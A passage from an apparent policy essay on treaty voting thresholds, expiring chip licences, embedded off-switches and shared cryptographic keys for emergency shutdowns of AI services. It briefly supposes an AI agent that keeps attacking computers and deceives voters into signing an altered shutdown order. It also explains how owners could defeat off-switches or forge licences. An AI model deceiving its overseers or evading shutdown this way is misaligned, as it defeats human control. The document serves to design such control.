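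The treaty should therefore never accept fewer than three yes votes, however many members are missing. When only three members can be reached, all three would have to agree, and the vote would fail to order a shutdown in about half of all real emergencies. That would be a bad tradeoff if members were often out of reach, but with standing delegates this should rarely happen.

The written findings are the best part of the American rule. A shutdown body could go further by having its secretariat call the missing members, log every attempt and keep trying for a fixed time before the lower threshold applies. That way, the members who want the order would not decide who counts as absent. Like a loan repayable on demand, the order could end as soon as the missing members return, unless the full body confirms it by the normal threshold.

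Later review can expose abuse even if it comes too late to undo the decision. Geithner answered senators' questions less than three weeks after the Bear Stearns loan, and the Board published its minutes in June 2008. After a systemic risk decision, the Treasury Secretary must notify Congress within three days and the GAO must investigate. The letter behind the June 2026 shutdown, by contrast, became public only through the press. Nine governments have no common congress or audit office, so their treaty would have to name a reviewer and give it access to the evidence.

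### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

The American officials all worked within one legal system. Congress granted their powers, saw how they used them and rewrote the rules two years later. A treaty among nine governments is much harder to amend, and a member that dislikes a decision can leave.

Federal Reserve governors are also appointed as individuals, supposedly for their expertise, and can make up their minds during a phone call, whereas a state's delegate represents a government with companies and alliances to protect. The ECB is a closer model because its governors come from many countries, but the EU's treaties forbid them to take instructions from their governments. Few states would accept that condition for a vote on shutting down their own companies' services.

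The unanimous votes of 2008 and 2023 are also a poor guide to a shutdown vote because nobody with power over the voters was pressing them to refuse. Bear Stearns had asked for its loan, and depositors were glad to have their money back. Officials in both crises had a weekend to work while the markets were closed, but an AI agent that is breaking into computer systems keeps going through the weekend.

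## Deciding what happens if no decision is reached

When the nine-member body in the earlier examples fails to reach its threshold, the AI service keeps running. A treaty could set the opposite default, with the service stopping unless enough members vote to keep it running. The European Central Bank's power to object to emergency loans works similarly, since the lending continues unless two-thirds of the votes go against it. Changing the default can reverse the outcome even if no member changes their opinion. Arms-control treaties have used both defaults.

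### Two ways to approve an inspection

Under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another. The inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, votes against it within 12 hours of receiving the request. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all Council members, who must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the state that asked nor the state under suspicion may vote.

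The Council has 41 members, according to the think tank FDD (2024), so it needs 31 votes to stop an inspection. The inspection therefore goes ahead if at least eleven members support it, abstain or don't respond. If the two states concerned both sit on the Council, nine of the others are enough.

Under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a member state that suspects a nuclear explosion can request an inspection, but it goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 Executive Council members vote for it within 96 hours. FAS's *Article IV*, a commentary on the treaty's inspection rules, traces the number to a long dispute between negotiators. Supporters of a "red-light" process wanted inspections to go ahead unless the Council voted against them. Others wanted a "green-light" process, which required a vote in favour first, and some of them sought a two-thirds majority before the two sides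 settled on 30 votes.

| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| Votes required | 31 of 41 to stop an inspection | 30 of 51 to start one |
| Time allowed | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Members who can block an inspection | 31 | 22 |
| Effect of a member who does not answer | helps the inspection | helps to block it |

Once inspectors are at work, the test-ban treaty switches the default to continuing. The inspectors must send the Council a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all members votes within 72 hours to end it. Drilling for radioactive samples needs a majority in favour, as does extending the inspection beyond 60 days. If the inspectors recommend stopping, they stop unless two-thirds of the Council disagrees. These provisions are in the treaty text published by CTBTO, the organisation preparing to carry it out.

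Neither procedure has a record of use. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the chemical weapons treaty took effect in 1997. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force because several states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so.

The lack of requests under the chemical weapons treaty is more surprising, because approval would be so easy. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection in April 2018, after a chemical attack on Douma. Instead, they launched air strikes a week after the attack. A state that requests an inspection has to accuse another state publicly, and the inspectors may find nothing. The Council can then examine whether the requesting state abused its right and should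 pay some of the cost.

The chemical weapons rule would make shutdowns far too easy. In a body of nine, blocking one would take three-quarters of the members, or seven votes, and only seven could vote because the member requesting the shutdown and the host state would stand aside. The service would stop if any of the seven agreed with the request or failed to answer. With the error rates used earlier, at least two of the eight members other than the host would see an emergency in 19% of cases where there was none, which is enough for a false shutdown because one could request it and another agree. If members take six hours on average to reply, all seven would answer within 12 hours only 36% of the time.

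Letting inspections go ahead by default makes sense because an unnecessary inspection does little harm compared with a hidden stock of nerve gas, but an unnecessary shutdown cuts off every user.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

In 2015 UN Security Council resolution 2231 lifted the Council's sanctions on Iran as part of a nuclear deal and created the "snapback", a procedure for restoring them. Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was significant non-performance. If the Council did not adopt a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted, they returned.

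Any permanent member could veto that resolution. Britain and France were both permanent members and parties to the deal, so either could make the complaint and then veto the resolution. In effect, one member could decide the outcome, though the rule appeared to leave it to all fifteen.

Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day period on 28 August 2025, according to The Algemeiner's *UN Security Council Decides Not to Lift Iran Sanctions* (2025). South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, proposed the draft that would have kept the sanctions lifted, and Mishra (2025) lists how each member voted. A week after the vote, Russia and China tried to delay the sanctions by six months.

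| Date in 2025 | Event | Yes–no–abstain |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | Britain, France and Germany notify the Council | |
| 19 September | Vote on keeping the sanctions lifted | 4–9–2 |
| 26 September | Vote on a six-month delay | 4–9–2 |
| 27 September, 8 pm in New York | The sanctions return | |

Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted yes both times, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) gives the time the sanctions were due to return.

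These votes show how much the default matters. Nine members opposed keeping the sanctions lifted. If the same nine had proposed new sanctions, they would have had exactly enough votes, but Russia or China could have vetoed the proposal. Under the snapback, the same nine votes brought back the measures in six old resolutions.

Russia and China disputed that the procedure had ever begun. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, Russia's representative argued that it had no legal, political or procedural grounds, and accused the three European states of violating the resolution themselves. China blamed the crisis on the United States, which had left the deal in 2018. CGTN's *UN Security Council fails to extend Iran sanctions relief* (2025) adds the objection that the Europeans had skipped the deal's 35-day dispute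 procedure. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification by one participant.

The wording favours Britain because it refers only to what the complaining state believes, but the dispute continued. After the second vote, Russia's representative declared, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", and Iran's foreign minister called the sanctions null and void, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records. Britain insisted that all UN members had to comply. A similar dispute arose in August 2020, when the United States tried to use the procedure two years after leaving the deal. Most Council members refused to accept the complaint because they no longer considered the United States a participant.

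When a measure can take effect without a majority for it, its opponents attack the complaint that triggered it. A shutdown treaty with a similar rule would need someone other than the members to certify each request. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Director-General of the treaty's organisation checks that a request for a challenge inspection meets the formal requirements before preparations begin.

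The snapback also could not make anyone enforce the sanctions. Unlike the snapback itself, extending the monitoring of the sanctions needed a vote in favour, so Russia and China could veto it in September 2026. A government that considered a shutdown order void could similarly let a service on its territory keep running. Chips that stop working without a renewed licence would remove that option.

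### Operating licences and the reversed threshold

An operating licence could be purely legal, requiring providers and cloud companies to stop a service when its permission expires. It could also be a signed digital file that the chips check. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists three parts of such a scheme: the licence, a meter that measures how much computing the chip has done, and a way to slow or stop a chip that has no valid licence.

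The case for letting licences expire is that a chip's owner, who controls what reaches the chip, can block a "stop" signal but cannot forge a signed renewal. For this reason, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes refusing to renew a licence as the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely.

If a service needs signatures from m of n members to keep running, it stops once a blocking minority of n − m + 1 members refuses. Requiring 6 of 9 signatures to continue is therefore equivalent to a 4-of-9 vote to shut down, as long as every member responds. At one extreme, Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence signed by any one of several major states, so that nobody could disable a user's chips unless all of those states refused. At the other extreme, if all nine members must sign, any one of them can stop the service, which brings back the unilateralist's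 curse.

The two rules are equivalent only when no members are absent. An absent member counts as a no in a vote to shut down, but as a refusal to sign when a licence comes up for renewal. The next table compares the two rules, assuming that reachable members judge as accurately as before and refuse to sign when they believe there is an emergency.

| Members unreachable | 4 of 9 to shut down: false shutdown | 4 of 9 to shut down: missed emergency | 6 of 9 to continue: false shutdown | 6 of 9 to continue: missed emergency |
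|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 3.3% | 15% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 9.9% | 47% | 0.006% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 26% | 100% | 0% |

If four members cannot be reached, the licence lapses even if the other five all want to keep it. Failure to reach a decision therefore leads to false shutdowns under this rule, whereas it leads to missed emergencies when members must vote to shut services down.

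If a service shuts down unless m members sign to keep it running, a captor that wants to halt a rival's service no longer needs yes votes. The members it controls can withhold their signatures, and it can cut off other members' communications so that they can't sign either. A captor that wants to protect a dangerous service has a harder task, because it needs m signatures.

The bounds that earlier limited the threshold now limit m, the number of signatures needed to continue the service. With two captured members and two unreachable ones, m can again be 3, 4 or 5, but the service now stops if at least seven, six or five members, respectively, do not sign. Five of nine is the only number of members needed to stop the service that works under both defaults. Requiring six signatures to continue would be too many, because the two captured and two unreachable members could end the service even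 if the other five all signed.

Licences also come up for renewal when nothing is wrong. Suppose they last a day, and each of the nine members independently fails to sign on 5% of days because of a holiday, a lost key or a broken connection. The service would stop by accident about once every four years if six signatures were enough, and on 37% of days if all nine were required. Real failures would cluster, since one network fault could cut off several members at once. Longer licences or a grace period would prevent many of these accidents, but both would also delay a justified shutdown.

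### Expiring rules and hostage-taking

Aarne and Petrie would also make the rules on AI chips expire, to stop owners from keeping old rules that suit them better. The major states or blocs that must all sign any change would give each version of the rules a limited life, for example three months. A clock on the chip would track the date, and the chip would lock if its owner had not installed a newer version in time. The earliest versions might last only a month, so that engineers could correct mistakes quickly.

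But expiry gives every approver leverage over the others. If one refuses to sign the next version, all the chips lock when the current one expires, so it can demand concessions in return for signing. The danger is greatest if that approver has secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips, because its refusal would then disable everyone else's chips while its own kept running.

Aarne and Petrie propose a lower threshold for extending the current version than for changing it. New rules would still need every approver, but a majority, for instance, could extend the old ones. A lone objector could then block a change without shutting anything down. This works less well in a small group. With three approvers, a majority is two, so any two could together refuse an extension and make demands of the third.

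Making extension too easy creates the opposite problem. If one signature is enough and the approvers agree on stricter rules, one of them could secretly extend the older version and keep using it in some of its own data centres, where the chips could not detect that a newer version existed. Chips could be made to prove remotely which version they are running, but a government could evade this check by claiming that some had been lost in transit. Each approver's signing key could also be kept in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not produce conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

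Aarne and Petrie also consider leaving the hostage power in place. Since AI development could affect all of humanity, one could argue that every major party should have to consent to it, and that a few states could use the leverage to demand more safety or a fairer share of the benefits. This is the argument for a veto, except that the veto blocks continued operation instead of a shutdown. It is stronger for research than for services, because a dispute between approvers that halts the training of a new model delays the developer, while one that halts a service takes away a tool that hospitals are using. They therefore suggest that the veto could apply to chips used for research, while chips that serve users fall back on a fixed set of permissions.

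### Guaranteed computing and rules that can only loosen

That fixed set is a baseline ruleset, which a chip would follow when its licence or current rules expired. It would permit computing too small to be dangerous, such as work on a small group of chips with little outside bandwidth. It could also permit particular tasks that the authorities had permanently approved, such as running a named model with named safeguards. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights.

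A baseline is hard to build, and nobody could reliably correct it later because an owner could refuse the update. Permanently approving a model is also risky, because its dangers may become clear only after years of use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* nevertheless raises the possibility of approving most popular models, so that most chips serving users would need no licence.

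A permanent list of exempt models would defeat the purpose of an emergency shutdown. If Fable 5 had been on such a list in June 2026, it would have kept running even if all nine members had refused to renew its licence. A shutdown treaty could instead permanently protect small-scale computing and ordinary non-AI work, and put named models on a list that expires. A hospital could then keep using an older, well-tested model during a shutdown, as long as the members had recently confirmed that model.

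The strongest protection for users would be a ratchet, under which rules can only become looser. The simplest version never forces anyone to install an update, so owners accept only changes that give them more freedom. This would prevent a future majority from imposing abusive rules, but nobody could tighten the rules after discovering a new danger or make owners fix a security flaw.

Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet would be unreasonable in many cases but might suit the aftermath of a major incident, if governments agreed that advanced AI was dangerous but didn't know how dangerous. New chips could then start with a ban on all large computations and gain exceptions as evidence of safety accumulated. Older chips would remain unrestricted, and better algorithms could eventually make even the permitted computations dangerous. A ratchet could therefore help governments reopen after a disaster,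 but it would not let them stop a service they had already allowed.

### Off-switches built into chips

The most detailed design for a chip that enforces its own licence comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. It spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip and gives each one a simple but essential part of the chip's normal work, such as adding numbers or routing data. Each block works as a dead man's switch, which stops a machine unless someone keeps signalling that it may run:

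1. The block generates a random number that it will use only once, and the chip's owner passes this to the licensing authority.
2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, adds to its allowance of operations.
4. Every operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the block stops doing its part of the work.

The allowance is also zero whenever the chip is switched on, so the owner gains nothing by restarting it. An old licence does not match a new random number. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors.

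Relying on signatures creates new ways to fail. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would stop for good, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. A thief with the keys could issue unlimited licences, which is one reason to require several independent parties to sign together. An attacker could also cut the connection between the chips and the authority. Petrie proposes making licences last long enough, for example several days, for contact to be restored by satellite or by carrying storage devices to the site.

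Letting a licence expire is a slow way to stop a service in an emergency. If the crisis begins at a random moment and the members refuse the next renewal, a three-day licence leaves the service running for another 36 hours on average, and for as long as 72. A one-day licence leaves it running for 12 hours on average. A 5-of-9 vote in which everyone agrees takes about four and a half hours, and a provider that cooperates can stop its model soon afterwards. Expiry is more useful as a backup for cases where a company or its government ignores the shutdown order.

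No one has built a chip with these blocks. Ansari classes embedded off-switches as technically plausible but says the technology still "requires R&D". The same review cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. On that estimate, if work began now, off-switches would become widespread between 2032 and the end of 2034.

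Petrie also expects practical obstacles. The leading chip designers would have to cooperate, and a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work. The random numbers amount to about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data, which could worry operators who keep their data centres off the internet. Other governments would want to examine the design, the factory and the handling of the keys before trusting them.

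Simpler versions could arrive sooner. Petrie earlier proposed an off-switch in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, using security features that existing chips have. This would be faster to deploy, but easier for someone with physical access to defeat. Ansari describes a RAND Corporation design in which a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires, and notes its similarity to an Intel product that unlocks processor features for customers who pay. Until chips can enforce expiry themselves, an expired licence will stop a service only if the provider or its cloud company complies, which national law would have to require.

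## Enforcing the threshold with shared cryptographic keys

If a treaty requires five votes out of nine but a secretariat holds the only key that signs shutdown orders or operating licences, whoever controls the secretariat can ignore the voting rule. Cryptographers can instead divide the key into nine shares, one per member, so that signing requires any five of them. Four members who conspire, or a thief who steals four shares, then cannot sign anything.

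### Splitting a secret by hand

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the basic method in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three points determine a quadratic curve, and k points determine a curve whose highest power is k − 1. To split a secret so that any three of five people can recover it, a dealer draws a random quadratic curve whose height at zero is the secret and gives each person a different point elsewhere on the curve.

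Suppose the secret is 7. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The dealer picks two random numbers between 0 and 16, here 3 and 5, and writes down the polynomial 7 + 3x + 5x². Member 1 gets the polynomial's value at x = 1, which is 15. Member 2 gets the value at x = 2, which is 33, or 16 after subtracting 17. Members 3, 4 and 5 get 10, 14 and 11.

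To recover the secret, members 1, 2 and 3 multiply their shares by 3, −3 and 1 and add the results:

3 × 15 − 3 × 16 + 1 × 10 = 7

The weights 3, −3 and 1 work for any quadratic a + bx + cx², because multiplying its values at 1, 2 and 3 by these weights and adding the results cancels the b and c terms and leaves a. Other groups of three members use different weights. For members 2, 4 and 5, the weights are 9, 12 and 14, and the weighted sum is 466, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17.

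Members 1 and 2 alone learn nothing about the secret, however much computing power they have. They know that the secret is 3 × 15 − 3 × 16 plus member 3's share, which is that share minus 3. If the share is 10, the secret is 7; if it is 11, the secret is 8; if it is 3, the secret is 0. Each of the 17 possible secrets matches exactly one possible share, and all are equally likely because the dealer chose the curve at random.

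Real keys are about 77 digits long, and so is the prime that replaces 17. A 5-of-9 rule uses a polynomial with powers up to x⁴.

### Signing without assembling the key

A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can calculate for a given text, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If members used Shamir's method alone, they would have to combine their shares into the private key on one computer to sign an order. Anyone who copied the key from that computer could sign any text from then on.

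A threshold signature avoids this. For example, a Schnorr signature, which is a widely used type, needs a fresh random number, r, and a number, c, that a public formula derives mainly from the text of the order. The core of the signature is r + c × key. Suppose r is 4, the members have split it with the polynomial 4 + 2x + x², and the text gives c = 5. Each member multiplies its share of the key by 5, adds its share of r and publishes only the result.

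| Member | Share of the key | Share of r | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 7 | 14 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 1 |

With the same weights as before, 3 × 14 − 3 × 7 + 1 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17. Someone who held the whole key, 7, would have calculated 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, which is also 5 modulo 17. The signature is the same, although nobody has seen the whole key.

Because c depends on an order's text, members who sign an order to suspend one customer contribute nothing towards an order to stop the whole model. The members must never use r twice, because anyone could then work out the key from the two signatures.

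In June 2024 the Internet Research Task Force published RFC 9591, which specifies a Schnorr threshold scheme called FROST. Its signers exchange two rounds of messages, and each contributes its own random numbers to r. RFC 9591 does not specify how members should create their shares without a dealer. The US standards agency, NIST, published a draft call for threshold schemes in 2023 and revised it in 2025. It wants to build a public collection of reference material, including threshold versions of signatures it has already standardised.

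### Creating and replacing shares

A dealer who draws the curve knows the key, and nine governments would struggle to agree on such a person. In 1991 Torben Pedersen described a way to share a key without a dealer. Every member draws its own random curve and gives each of the others a point on it. Each member then adds the points it receives to a point from its own curve, and the total is its share. The key is the sum of the secrets behind all the curves. If five members chose 2, 11, 4, 16 and 8, the key would be 41 modulo 17, which is 7, and no member would know it. The members also publish check values so that the others can detect anyone who hands out inconsistent points.

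Thieves may collect shares slowly, one member at a time. The members can defeat them by periodically refreshing the shares. To do this, they jointly generate a random curve that equals zero at x = 0, such as 4x + 2x², and each member adds the curve's value at its own x to its share.

| Member | Old share | Number added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 | 6 |
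| 4 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| 5 | 11 | 2 | 13 |

The new shares still give 7, because 3 × 4 − 3 × 15 + 6 = −27, and −27 + 34 = 7. A thief who stole member 1's share before the refresh and the shares of members 2 and 3 afterwards would calculate 3 × 15 − 3 × 15 + 6 and get 6 instead of 7.

Members can use a similar procedure to issue shares to a new group when someone joins or leaves. The public key stays the same, so nobody has to change the machines that check signatures. But the old shares still work too. In a 5-of-9 body, any five governments that kept their old shares could still sign orders together, though one departing government could not sign alone, so a new key is safer after a large change of membership.

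The cryptography stops only groups smaller than the threshold from acting on their own. With a threshold of five out of nine, any five members could reissue the shares among themselves and leave out the other four, or rebuild the key and hand it to one government. Treaty rules and inspections of the devices that store the shares would have to prevent that. Lost shares are also a danger, because if five members lost theirs, the remaining four could never sign again.

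### One joint signature or several separate ones

A simpler design has each member sign with its own ordinary key, and the machine counts the signatures. In *Part II* of the series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) give a short program that does this for updates to the rules on AI chips. It holds a list of authorised signers, ignores signatures from unknown or repeated signers, checks each remaining signature against the update, and accepts the update once it has counted k valid signatures.

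Separate signatures leave a record of who approved the order. A FROST signature looks the same whichever members made it, which would suit a body that wanted sealed votes, though the signers themselves know who took part. Counting separate signatures also makes it easy to set several thresholds. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within fixed limits. A shutdown body could enforce its two thresholds the same way, with machines that require four members' signatures if the technical panel has also signed and six if it has not.

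An update can also change the list of signers or the number of signatures needed. If five votes were enough for that kind of update, five members could remove the other four from every chip in the world. Changing the voters should therefore take more votes than any shutdown.

### Sixteen years of root key ceremonies

The longest public test of a shared key comes from the Domain Name System, which turns names such as example.org into computers' numerical addresses. Digital signatures let a computer check that an address is genuine, and the chain of keys used to verify those signatures starts with a single root key.

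ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, has kept this key since 2010 in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia. Each site has seven crypto officers, volunteers from the internet community around the world, and three must take part before a device will sign. Seven other volunteers hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and any five of them could help restore the root key if ICANN lost the devices at both sites.

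Four times a year, officers travel to one of the sites for a ceremony that ICANN scripts line by line and broadcasts online. ICANN's staff open the safes, and the officers open deposit boxes inside, which hold the cards for the device. The device then signs the working keys for the next three months. The officers check that everyone follows the script but need not judge whether signing is wise.

In February 2020, the lock on a safe in California failed the day before an ICANN key-signing ceremony. Locksmiths drilled the safe open, and the ceremony took place four days late. Nothing went offline because ICANN schedules each ceremony well before the old signatures expire. A shutdown body would not have that extra time in an emergency if its key shares were stuck in a jammed safe.

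The pandemic was harder to deal with because the officers could not travel. ICANN held the April 2020 ceremony in California with a handful of staff. Officers sent in the keys to their deposit boxes and watched by video, and the device signed nine months of working keys instead of three. The improvisation was sensible and everyone involved agreed to it, but that day one organisation's staff held everything that the 3-of-7 rule normally keeps apart. A shutdown treaty should specify in advance whether members may ever lend out their shares. Signing for nine months would also be a poor precedent for operating licences, because members could not let a service's licence lapse until the nine months were up.

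Replacing the root key takes years. ICANN first changed it in October 2018, a year late, because some network operators' systems weren't ready. In the current change, the new key appeared in the system on 11 January 2025 (IANA, *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*). It began signing on 11 October 2026, and ICANN plans to revoke the old one on 11 January 2027, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. ICANN said the switch had gone as planned, although it was looking into reports that some systems had been affected. A month earlier, Branscombe had warned in *Key change* (2026) that AI-written software might have its own settings and miss the change.

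Many computers learn the new key automatically. The old key signs the new one, and the computers accept it after seeing it for a set period. AI chips could change keys in the same way if the old key's signatures are still trustworthy when the change begins.

### Two thefts from shared wallets

The Ronin network, built for the online game Axie Infinity, had a "bridge" that held users' cryptocurrency. Nine validators each had a key, and a withdrawal needed five signatures, the same threshold as in the shutdown example. But Sky Mavis, the game's developer, ran four of the validators, and in November 2021 it got permission to sign for a fifth to cope with a rush of users. The arrangement ended the next month, but nobody cancelled the permission. In March 2022 thieves who had broken into Sky Mavis used the five signatures to take cryptocurrency worth about $600 million, and nobody noticed for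 six days. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers.

If each of the nine keys had a 1% chance of theft in a given year, independently of the others, thieves would get five or more in about one year in 80 million. If a single break-in with the same 1% chance yields five keys, the chance is 1% a year. The thieves needed to capture only one organisation, so the effective threshold was one organisation, even though the software required five keys. A treaty body would have the same weakness if several members bought their signing devices from one contractor, or if a large ally stored a small country's share as a favour.

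Sky Mavis responded by raising the threshold to eight of nine. That suits a bridge, where a late withdrawal does little harm, but in the shutdown example an 8-of-9 rule misses 56% of real emergencies. Separating the keys would have done more than raising the threshold. In August 2024 a faulty update left the bridge without a proper check on how many validators had approved a withdrawal. People exploited the flaw to take about $12 million, which they returned. Drafters tend to argue about the number k, but the code that counts approvals also has to be tested.

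Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025 even though the thieves did not steal its approvers' keys. Several approvers had to sign any transfer from one of its main wallets. Their signatures were genuine, but the thieves had altered the web page they used so that it showed a routine transfer, while the text they signed handed over control of the wallet. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, later said he had not fully checked the details on his signing device.

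More approvers would not have prevented the Bybit theft, because they would all have looked at the same altered page. An AI system capable of breaking into computers might attack a shutdown vote in the same way, for instance by showing members an order against one service while they sign an order against another. Each member should therefore sign on a device with its own screen that displays the exact text being signed, and members' devices should come from different suppliers if possible. A shutdown order is short enough to display in full, since it only needs to name the provider, the service, the level at which it must stop and the time at which the order ends. Before signing, delegates could also read out a short code that their devices calculate from the text, and stop if the codes differ.

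### What a valid signature leaves open

At Bybit, the right people signed, but they had misjudged what they were approving. Nine valid signatures in a shutdown vote could likewise mean that nine governments had studied the evidence or that all nine had trusted the same mistaken report. The signatures also wouldn't show whether any member had voted under threat.

A government holds each share, so it would need rules about which of its officials can use it. A member could split its share again by Shamir's method, for example so that two of three officials must agree to use it. One corrupt official or stolen device would then not be enough to capture the member's vote, but finding a second official at night would take time. This safeguard has limits. Aarne and Petrie considered giving each state's votes to several independent representatives, and expected governments to press them to vote as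 a bloc.

For now, a company's staff would still have to carry out the order, and they could refuse. The signature would spare them from having to judge whether the order is genuine. An engineer who gets a telephone call at 3 a.m. from someone who sounds like a minister has good reason to hesitate, but could check a signature in under a second. The signed order could arrive by any route, including on a storage device carried by hand.

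Cutting the power would be a last resort in a data centre under international monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that if every chip is in such a facility, the operator can cut power to all of them from a single point, and they expect this to remain reliable when subtler methods fail. The two events in which backup power kept ordinary data centres running suggest that the cutoff should be tested. International inspectors on the site could check the signatures themselves before anyone cut the power, but a host government could still stop them from reaching the switch.

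A shared key would also leave governments with the powers they already have. The Commerce Department ended access to Fable 5 in June 2026 with a letter, and it could do the same after nine members had created a shared key. The threshold binds a government only if it gives up its other ways of stopping the service, or if the machines respond only to the key.

### How close AI chips are to a shared key

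In April 2026, Ansari rated multi-party control of AI computing "speculative", the lowest of four levels, meaning that no one has a clear path to building it. Off-switches inside chips rank one level higher. The proposals mostly concern training. Belfield, for example, described large training runs that could start only after every party had signed. The same locks could control the chips that run a service.

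The mathematics is decades old, so its difficulty doesn't explain the low rating. Ansari's open questions are practical, such as how to manage the keys and how much delay the signatures would add.

Nothing published since seems to have closed the gap. In July, Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include kill switches and three include licences that chips check offline, but the comparison has no category for keys that several governments share. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips that refuse to run work without a valid signature are two to five years away. Petrie and Aarne thought outside researchers could develop a working version of their design for $10 million to $100 million, and hoped to see it in use at scale by 2027.

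Putting the check in the firmware of existing chips would be quicker. The H100, for instance, accepts only firmware with a valid signature, which it checks against keys fused into the chip at the factory. But the manufacturer alone signs the firmware. It could install a program that requires five governments' approval and remove it with the next update, so the effective threshold would again be one, and the manufacturer's home government could pressure it to do so. Someone with physical access to a chip may also be able to make it skip the check. Firmware might be good enough for a trial among friendly governments, but a state that distrusts the United States would probably not accept it.

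### Keys fixed in hardware

Petrie's off-switch has the public key built into the chip's circuits, so nobody can replace it later, by mistake or on purpose. This is a strong protection against tampering, but if someone finds a flaw in the signature method, nobody can correct it.

That risk became more concrete on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They are withholding their methods and did not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the findings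 affect any particular chip design.

An attacker who broke the signature method could bypass the threshold by forging signatures without any member's key share. If chips need a signed licence to keep running, the forger could keep a dangerous service going even if all nine members refused to renew its licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists licence forgery as a key risk of such schemes. If machines stop when they receive a signed order, the forger could shut down any service.

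Three days before the companies' statement, the National Security Agency told operators of sensitive American systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the agency wants them to list where they use public keys and deal with equipment they cannot patch. The agency stresses that being able to replace cryptography matters as much as its strength. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that some equipment bought now may be impossible to secure later. A chip with its key in the circuits cannot be patched, by design. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that a generation of AI chips remains useful for leading work for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears, so a broken key could stay in service for years.

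Petrie and Aarne recommended in 2025 that a post-quantum method be built in from the start. FROST would not qualify because it produces Schnorr signatures, which a large quantum computer could break. Threshold versions of the post-quantum standards are harder to design, but counting separate post-quantum signatures needs no new mathematics. However, Otto notes that Anthropic published other results around the start of December that weaken the mathematics behind two of those standards. Anthropic said the results did not break the two standards in practice, but that it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run.

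Relying on any single method would therefore be unwise. Petrie proposes using different methods across the thousands of security blocks on each chip, so that a forger who defeats one method unlocks only some of the blocks. A chip could also carry a spare public key of a different type, which the members would leave unused until they needed to replace the main one. If the chips instead accept new keys by update, the members can repair them, but whoever can sign an update can also change who votes, so the treaty would need to require the higher threshold for updates.

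Petrie's most unusual block uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in it and gives the licensing authority a copy. To renew a licence, the authority sends 50 bits that the block selects at random. Even if monthly renewals and some restarts had exposed half of the bits after five years, a forger would need about 33 million guesses, which would take roughly a year at one guess a second.

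Nine members could share that authority by splitting each bit with Shamir's method, so that five of them could recover the 50 bits the block has asked for without revealing the others. Four members could not work out the other bits from their shares, whatever advances are made in mathematics or computing. The nine members would need a very large archive, because every block has its own secrets, and they would have to trust the factory to delete its copy of those secrets.

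## Setting thresholds for the first pause, its extension and the restart

A treaty can set different voting thresholds for different decisions, since a machine that counts signatures can require four for one kind of order and six for another. The treaty could require fewer votes to order a short, narrow pause than to extend or widen it.

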